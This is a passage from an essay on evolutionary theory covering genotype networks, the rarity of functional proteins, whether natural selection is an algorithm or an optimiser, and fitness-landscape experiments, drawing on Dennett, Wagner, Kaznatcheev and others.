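A word game shows the basic idea. WORD can become GENE by way of WORE, GORE and GONE. Each step changes one letter and gives a real word, but GENE and WORD don't have the same letter in any position. In a genotype network, each step must also preserve the function.

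Suppose a protein carries oxygen. A mutation replaces one of its amino acids, and the new version carries oxygen just as well, so the animals that have it survive. Later, another mutation replaces a different amino acid, again without harm. Mutations that stop the protein from working keep occurring, but selection removes them. After enough harmless steps, almost every amino acid in the protein may have changed, even though every ancestor had a working version.

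Moving along the network also changes what the protein could become next. Each sequence on it has its own neighbours, some of which do something new. A population spreads out over many of these sequences, so its members can together reach far more new functions than if they all had the same sequence.

Wagner calculates how far such a network could reach. Suppose each genotype has S neighbours and a fraction v of them keep its function. The calculation links one genotype to vS neighbours, then links each of those to vS of its own, and so on. At a distance of k changes from the start, about v(S − k) of a genotype's links lead further out. The network stops spreading when that number falls below one, at a fraction 1 − 1/(vS) of the greatest possible distance. With 5,000 neighbours and one in ten keeping the function, the network reaches 99.8 per cent of that distance. The calculation assumes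 that robustness is the same everywhere, and Wagner warns that real networks probably look little like this random one.

Wagner and his colleagues tested the idea on metabolism, the chemical reactions that keep a cell supplied with energy and materials. Biologists know of more than 5,000 reactions that enzymes speed up, so a metabolism can be written as a row of ones and zeros showing which of these reactions an organism can carry out. The team used a computer to add or delete reactions one at a time, keeping a change only if the cell could still live on glucose. Some of the resulting metabolisms differed from each other in more than 70 per cent of their reactions. For most pairs, most of the new abilities that one metabolism could gain by changing a single reaction were ones the other could not gain in a single change.

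These are calculations about simplified cells. The method usually agrees with experiments, but its predictions can be wrong when a cell has an enzyme but fails to switch it on at the right time. Each step also adds or removes a whole reaction, as might happen when a bacterium picks up a gene from another species, so a single step may be a jump of a thousand letters or more in the Library of Mendel.

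Natural proteins give more direct evidence. Among six haemoglobins from plants and animals, some pairs had the same amino acid at as few as 12.4 per cent of positions, and only four of 97 amino acids were the same in all six. Their folded shapes are still very similar, and Wagner cites evidence that many such proteins share an ancestor. He also compared 16,574 proteins of known structure and function. Even when two proteins with the same structure differed only moderately, more than half of the enzyme functions found near one were absent near the other.

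### How common are working sequences?

In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak looked for working proteins without starting from a natural one. They made 6 trillion proteins of 80 random amino acids each and searched for any that would bind ATP, which cells use to carry energy. Each protein was attached to the RNA that encoded it, so they could use that RNA to copy the successful proteins and select again. They found four kinds of ATP-binding protein, apparently unrelated to each other or to any known natural protein. Szostak told ASBMB Today, a biochemistry magazine, that about one sequence in 10^11 worked.

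The figures for RNA are similar. According to *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, a 2026 review, about one random sequence in 10^12 or 10^13 can act as one of several known ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up a chemical reaction. A typical experiment starts with 10^15 sequences, so it should contain hundreds of ribozymes. They are this common because many different sequences can speed up the same reaction.

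Binding a molecule is easier than doing what most natural enzymes do. *Modern and prebiotic amino acids support distinct structural profiles in proteins* reports that 20 to 50 per cent of a random protein library stayed dissolved at 30 to 37°C, but a dissolved protein may have no useful function. *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase* describes a new enzyme that researchers found in a library of unnatural proteins. They had designed the library, however, and they note that fully random sequences rarely fold well.

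Miller (2025), in *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*, argues that working proteins are extremely rare among possible sequences. He works at the Biologic Institute, an organisation that supports intelligent design. He uses experiments on β-lactamase, an enzyme of 263 amino acids that lets bacteria survive penicillin-like antibiotics. After seven random amino acid changes, about 19 per cent of the enzymes still worked, and after 14 changes only 0.6 per cent did. Miller extrapolates from this decline to estimate how much a sequence could differ from the natural enzyme and still work. A random sequence has about one chance in 10^74 of falling within the boundary he chose, and he calculates that at most one in 10^72 of the sequences inside it works. Multiplying these gives at most one working sequence in 10^146. A more generous assumption about harmless mutations raises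 the limit to one in 10^119.

| Function | Length in amino acids | Possible sequences | Share that work | Implied number that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an antibiotic out of a cell | 50 | about 10^65 | about 1 in 10^8 | about 10^57 |
| Binding ATP | 80 | about 10^104 | about 1 in 10^11 | about 10^93 |
| Working as β-lactamase | 263 | about 10^342 | at most 1 in 10^146 to 1 in 10^119 | at most 10^196 to 10^223 |

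The first row comes from a 2019 experiment that Miller cites. The figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. Keefe and Szostak accepted any sequence that performed a simple task, whereas Miller counts sequences near one natural enzyme and treats the number further away as effectively zero. He leaves out unrelated proteins that might do the same job in another way. Even so, his limit allows more working versions of β-lactamase than there are particles in the observable universe, so in Dennett's terms they could be Vast in number and still a Vanishing fraction of all possible sequences.

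His figures also don't show that these versions are isolated. The steep decline comes from accumulating random changes without removing the failures, whereas selection removes them from a lineage as it evolves. When the experimenters removed failures too, the share of further changes that the enzyme tolerated levelled off at about a third. If that share held for all 4,997 neighbours of a β-lactamase, more than 1,600 would work, which is easily enough for Wagner's argument. The experiment covered only a short distance, so robustness might fall at greater distances. But Miller says that two proteins are unlikely to share a function below about 40 per cent identity, and the haemoglobins have drifted well past that point.

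None of these numbers is a rate for whole genomes. Even a simple bacterium needs hundreds of genes that work together, and biologists can't calculate a rate for whole genomes by multiplying the rates for separate genes, because one gene's usefulness depends on the others. Nobody has measured what share of the Library of Mendel would produce a living thing. Even if biologists knew that share, they couldn't tell from it how easily a lineage could get from one working genome to the next.

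People may soon be able to reach parts of the Library that evolution has not. Woolfson, who co-founded a company that designs genomes, expects AI, large biological datasets and synthetic DNA to make the space possible to map. In 2025, Samuel King and colleagues reported that AI models had generated complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them produced working viruses. This slightly extends the part of the Library that is accessible from existing genomes. The bacteriophage genomes are only a few thousand letters long, and the models were trained on genomes that had already evolved. The new viruses also needed living bacteria to read their DNA.

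## Whether evolution is a search, and whether it optimises

Routes between working genomes matter only if something moves lineages along them. In chapter 2, Dennett argues that natural selection does this and that it is an algorithm, a mechanical procedure like long division. An algorithm in his sense works in any medium, so long division gives the same answer in pencil as in chalk. Each step is simple enough to need no intelligence, and carrying out the steps correctly always produces the result.

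An algorithm can use chance. Someone doing long division can guess the next digit at random, check it and adjust it, and will still get the right answer. Dennett admits, though, that natural selection guarantees only that well-adapted organisms tend to leave more offspring, since lightning may still strike the best of them.

### What a coin-toss tournament guarantees

In a knockout tournament of coin tosses, 1,024 people compete in pairs. One person in each pair tosses, the other calls, and the loser leaves. After ten rounds, the one person left has won ten times in a row. Each entrant had a one in 1,024 chance of doing this, but somebody was certain to. The winner has no special talent and is no more likely than anyone else to win an eleventh toss.

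Dennett uses the tournament to correct what he calls perhaps the most common misunderstanding of Darwinism, that natural selection is a procedure for producing human beings. The tournament had to produce a winner, but someone else could have won. In the same way, evolution could be an algorithm and have produced human beings without being an algorithm for producing them (p. 56).

A tennis tournament is different because its winner would probably do well again. Bumpy courts would make luck more important, but the better players would still tend to reach the later rounds. Changing the game each round would weaken that tendency more. If the rounds were tennis, chess, golf and billiards, the best golfers might be eliminated at chess, and the champion might be the second-worst billiards player in the field. Likewise, selection can build up an ability only if the conditions that reward it last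 for a while.

### Can openers and the tape of life

Miłkowski (2009), in *Is Evolution Algorithmic?*, objects that Dennett's three conditions are too easy to meet. A can opener meets them, since it can be manual or electric, using it takes no intelligence, and the can ends up open. But nobody thinks it computes anything. Miłkowski distinguishes processes that a computer can simulate from processes that are themselves computations, and he sees little reason to count evolution as a computation.

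He makes the point with the evolutionary algorithms that engineers use. These programs create a population of candidate solutions, score each one, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat. The programmer has to write the scoring function, and nature has none. Without it, all that remains is a description of organisms undergoing natural selection and changing indefinitely, which restates Darwin's theory and adds no predictions.

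Dennett had already conceded on page 59 that any process can count as algorithmic. He thinks the description is worth using when it explains something puzzling, such as why the grains of sand on a beach are so similar in size (the waves sort them). So calling evolution an algorithm is less of a discovery than his chapter suggests. But his larger claim is that mindless, repeated selection can produce good designs, and selection can happen without anything computing a fitness score, as when a lion catches the slowest antelope.

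Gould objected on historical grounds, arguing in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if we could replay the tape of life, humans would almost certainly not appear. In a 1997 essay that Miłkowski quotes, Gould accepted that we might predict a few things from natural selection, such as wings in flying animals, but said that the actual course of evolution also depended on too many accidents, including occasional meteor impacts.

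Dennett agrees with Gould about the replay if "we" means our particular species, but thinks Gould would probably be wrong if "we" meant air-breathing vertebrates that live on land. His evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. Dennett quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who expected eyes to evolve again in a replay and would have bet on flight, which has evolved four times. Maynard Smith agreed with Gould that nobody could predict which groups of animals would survive.

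Selection could be an algorithm even though accidents affect its outcome, because an algorithm's result can depend on its input, and Miłkowski points out that a meteor can be part of the input. How much of evolutionary history would repeat is a separate question. Convergence gives good reason to expect eyes to evolve again, but much less reason to expect creatures with language and technology, since we know of only one lineage that has produced them.

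### How selection differs from chance

Someone typing at random would need about 10^40 attempts to produce Dawkins's 28-character sentence about the weasel. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, compare this with a version that keeps each letter once it is correct. With 27 keys, each character takes 27 keystrokes on average, so the whole sentence takes about 28 × 27, or 756. Dawkins's own program could lose correct letters because it did not lock them, but it also built on partial successes.

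Besides having a fixed target, the example makes the search easier by counting each correct letter separately, whatever the other letters are. If only complete words counted, getting seven of the eight letters in "Methinks" right would not count, and a blind typist would need about 27^8, or 280 billion, attempts to produce the word. Selection would be no better than chance if only the complete sentence counted.

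The phrase therefore shows that selection can be enormously faster than chance, but not that this happens in nature. Whether it does depends on how often a small change helps on its own, and in real genes the effect of one change often depends on others.

### What counts as optimising

Optimisation requires a space of candidates, a ranking of them from worse to better, and a procedure that tends to find the better ones. Johnston, Ahnert and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary Dynamics in a Simple Model of Self-Assembly*, describe evolution as optimisation over the space of all possible genomes. Their computer model has all three parts. The candidates are sets of rules for joining square tiles, ranked by comparing the resulting shape with a target, and the procedure copies higher-ranked sets more often, with random mutations.

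Evolution also has a space of candidates, and the Library of Mendel is a simplified version of it. Evolution's procedure is much more limited than the word "search" suggests, because no organism surveys the Library. Dennett summarises simple hill-climbing in a "Local Rule": never step down, and step up whenever possible. He warns on page 191 that this can leave a population stuck on a local peak. The best design may also be one that no available mutation can produce, like the missing tusk length.

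Some populations evolve as if they could look ahead, though the process involves no foresight. Dennett discusses work by the chemist Manfred Eigen on viruses, which evolve as a large cloud of slightly different genomes. Variants that work nearly as well as the main type leave many copies, and those copies produce further variants. The cloud therefore spreads along ridges in the fitness landscape and leaves the valleys mostly unexplored. Since higher peaks are more likely to be near ridges, the viruses adapt faster than simple models predict.

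The ranking is the hardest part to find in nature. Fitness depends on the environment, and organisms change their own environments by eating, building and competing. Sometimes there is no stable order. Male side-blotched lizards in California use three mating strategies, and each can spread when a particular one of the others is common, as in rock, paper, scissors. Selection keeps changing how common each strategy is without moving the population towards a best one. Dennett makes a similar point about Eigen's viruses, whose fitness landscape changes as they evolve.

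Evolution optimises only in a limited sense. When conditions are steady, it tends to make organisms better suited to them, but over longer periods there may be no single quantity it increases. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, thinks the hill-climbing picture has been useful in mathematics but has misled people into seeing evolution as an optimisation procedure with a purpose.

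### Annealing

Dennett also compares natural selection with annealing, in which a blacksmith repeatedly heats a piece of metal and lets it cool. As the molten metal first cools, crystals form in many places at once and fit together badly. Reheating it below its melting point breaks up some of the crystals and lets them settle into a stronger arrangement, so the blacksmith can strengthen the metal without knowing where any crystal should go.

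Computer scientists turned this into a general method called simulated annealing. A program makes random changes to a candidate solution and keeps every improvement. It also accepts a change for the worse with probability e^(−d/T), where d is the size of the loss and T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. At T = 1 it accepts a loss of 1 about 37 per cent of the time, but at T = 0.1 only about once in 22,000 tries. The program can therefore leave a poor peak early on and settle on a better one as the temperature falls.

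Genetic drift can have an effect similar to that of simulated annealing, since a slightly harmful variant sometimes spreads through a small population by chance. But nature has no equivalent of annealing's scheduled drop in temperature. Populations can also get around a fitness valley along genotype networks, as Overcoming Bias' *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?* discusses. None of this guarantees the best design, and Dennett notes that simulated annealing can get stuck too.

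### Measuring optimisation in bits

In 2008, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how much optimisation an outcome reflects. Rank all the possible outcomes, count those that are at least as good as the one that occurred, and divide by the total:

bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

Each bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough. Only one of the 27^28 possible strings matches Dawkins's sentence exactly, so reaching it scores 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits. A string with one wrong letter scores about 124 bits, because 729 strings are at least that close.

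The measure needs a ranking, so it works well for the sentence and less well for organisms whose fitness changes with their surroundings. It also depends only on the result, not on how the result came about. A monkey that typed the sentence by luck would also score 133 bits. The champion coin-tosser scores 10 bits when entrants are ranked by consecutive wins, since one in 1,024 does that well, but the champion is no better at tossing coins than the other entrants. To credit a process with optimisation, we need to know that it would reliably reach good outcomes again.

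### A landscape with many peaks and easy routes

For most of the twentieth century, biologists could only guess at the shapes of fitness landscapes. Wright worried that they would have a huge number of peaks, most of them low, and that populations would get stuck on them. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) tested this on the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They varied nine letters of a gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks, which allows 4^9, or 262,144, variants. They created the variants, grew the bacteria together in a low dose of the antibiotic, and counted each variant before and after. This let them measure the fitness of 99.7 per cent of the possible variants.

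The enzyme appeared not to work in about 93 per cent of the variants. The landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as the team would expect if fitness were completely random, and 408 of them had lower fitness than the natural version. When the team simulated evolution on the landscape, more than 75 per cent of populations reached one of the 74 high peaks, although Wright's reasoning implies that most should have got stuck on lower ones.

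They succeeded because the high peaks had wider slopes. Uphill steps led to a typical low peak from only 28 variants, but to a typical high peak from 93,597, or 69 per cent of the connected landscape. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares the high peaks to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn.

The number of possible routes also helps. A variant that differs from a peak at five places could reach it by up to 120 direct routes, one for each order of the five changes. At that distance, 21 per cent of direct routes rose at every step, which would be about 25 of the 120. At nine changes only 1 per cent did, but there are up to 362,880 direct routes, so thousands could still rise at every step. Two-dimensional pictures of hills don't show this because they have so few directions.

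Most populations could reach several high peaks, and chance determined which one they climbed. This partly supports both Gould's view and Dennett's, because nobody could have predicted the final DNA sequence, but the bacteria were likely to end up resisting the antibiotic well.

Later experiments have also found many peaks. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* and *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* cover short stretches of DNA where proteins attach to control genes. Both papers measure how strongly each sequence controls a gene, which may not match fitness.

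| Landscape | Peaks | Peaks above the natural version | Share above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine letters of an enzyme gene | 514 | 106 | 21% |
| Binding site for TetR | 2,092 | 58 | 3% |
| Binding site for CRP | 2,154 | 61 | 3% |
| Binding site for Fis | 2,312 | 172 | 7% |
| Binding site for IHF | 2,453 | 199 | 8% |

*How far can you go?*, a review, describes another study of the enzyme that Papkou and colleagues used, in which D'Costa and colleagues found that the highest peak was accessible from most starting sequences. These results suggest that ruggedness is less of an obstacle than Wright feared. But they come from very short stretches of DNA, and the enzyme experiment held conditions constant, so they can't be used to judge how easy it is to climb in a landscape of whole genomes.

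### When even the nearest peak is too far

Kaznatcheev shows that on some landscapes selection would not easily carry a species to the nearest peak, contrary to what Wright assumed. An uphill route can take far more steps than the number of letters that differ between its start and its end, because some changes may later be reversed. Suppose that two mutations are harmful separately but useful together, and that a third makes each of them helpful in turn but becomes a burden once both are in place. A population that gained the third mutation, then the other two, and then lost the third would have taken four uphill steps to end up two letters from where it began.

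Many such detours can combine. Kaznatcheev studied a standard model in which each site in a genome has two possible versions and its effect depends on K other sites. If K is zero, every direct route to the single peak rises all the way. If K is two or more, some landscapes have starting points from which the length of every uphill route grows exponentially with the number of sites. If the length doubled with every two sites added, a genome of 80 sites could need about a trillion steps to reach a peak, even though no two genomes would differ at more than 80 sites.

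Sex, drift and larger mutations might offer shortcuts, but probably not on every landscape. Kaznatcheev shows that if a widely held assumption in computer science is correct, every evolutionary process will be slow to reach a local peak on some landscapes with K = 2. He also describes landscapes with a single peak and a short uphill route to it from every starting point, on which a population that picks its uphill steps at random would still take an extremely long time, on average, to reach the peak.

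These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how common they are in nature, but they undermine the assumption that a species must already be at a peak because it has had a long time to climb. A slowdown in adaptation is also weak evidence of a peak, since improvements usually get smaller as a population adapts. Kaznatcheev gives the example of immune cells that adapt to an infection within days and typically stop after six to eight DNA changes. The experimenters had not checked whether any further single mutation would have helped.

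### Forms that appear more often

Selection can only choose among variants that arise, and some arise far more often than others. Martin and colleagues explain this with monkeys who type computer programs instead of sentences. Typing a string of 1,000 alternating zeros and ones directly would take 1,000 correct keystrokes, while typing a program that prints "01" 500 times would take only 21. Genes affect a body through development, which makes them more like the program than the string, so simple and repetitive forms should appear unusually often.

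The team tested the idea on Dawkins's biomorphs. They drew all 46 million figures within a limited range of gene values and found that some shapes, mostly simple ones, came from many orders of magnitude more genotypes than others. They then simulated populations that could evolve either of two improved shapes. Over a range of fitness values, the shape that mutations produced more often took over first, even though the other was fitter.

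RNA seems to show the same bias as the biomorph drawings. Martin and colleagues cite a comparison of 68 natural RNA structures, each 126 letters long. RNA of that length has about 10^12 conceivable shapes, but all 68 structures were among the 96 shapes that random sequences produce most often. Selection still mattered, because a random sequence with the right shape would rarely do the right job. But selection seems to have acted almost entirely on shapes that were easy to find, so a structure that is common in nature is not necessarily the best one.

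### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never check the same point twice, including blind sampling, do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning heights to the points in a space. This result became known as the "no free lunch" theorem. It holds because, if every assignment is equally likely, the heights already seen give no information about the others, so a fit genome's neighbours are no more likely to be fit than any other unchecked genome.

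The mathematician William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, used the theorem in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). He argued that natural selection can do better than chance only on a landscape that suits it, and that such a landscape needs an intelligent source. Wolpert reviewed the book and complained that its argument was too vague to be judged right or wrong.

The theorem averages over landscapes that are mostly random, and real ones are not random. The neighbours of a working protein, for example, often work too. In the data from Papkou and colleagues, only about 7 per cent of the variants had a working enzyme, but about two-thirds of the single-letter neighbours of a working variant also worked. On a random landscape, the two shares would be about the same.

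Dembski is right that selection depends on the landscape, and Kaznatcheev's examples show that some landscapes with plenty of structure are still hard to climb. But the theorem doesn't explain where helpful structure comes from. In proteins, much of it comes from ordinary chemistry. Why chemistry has the laws it does is a question about physics, not an objection to natural selection. Dennett never claimed that selection could work without regularities. On page 65, he has Darwin ask for order and time, and promise design in return.
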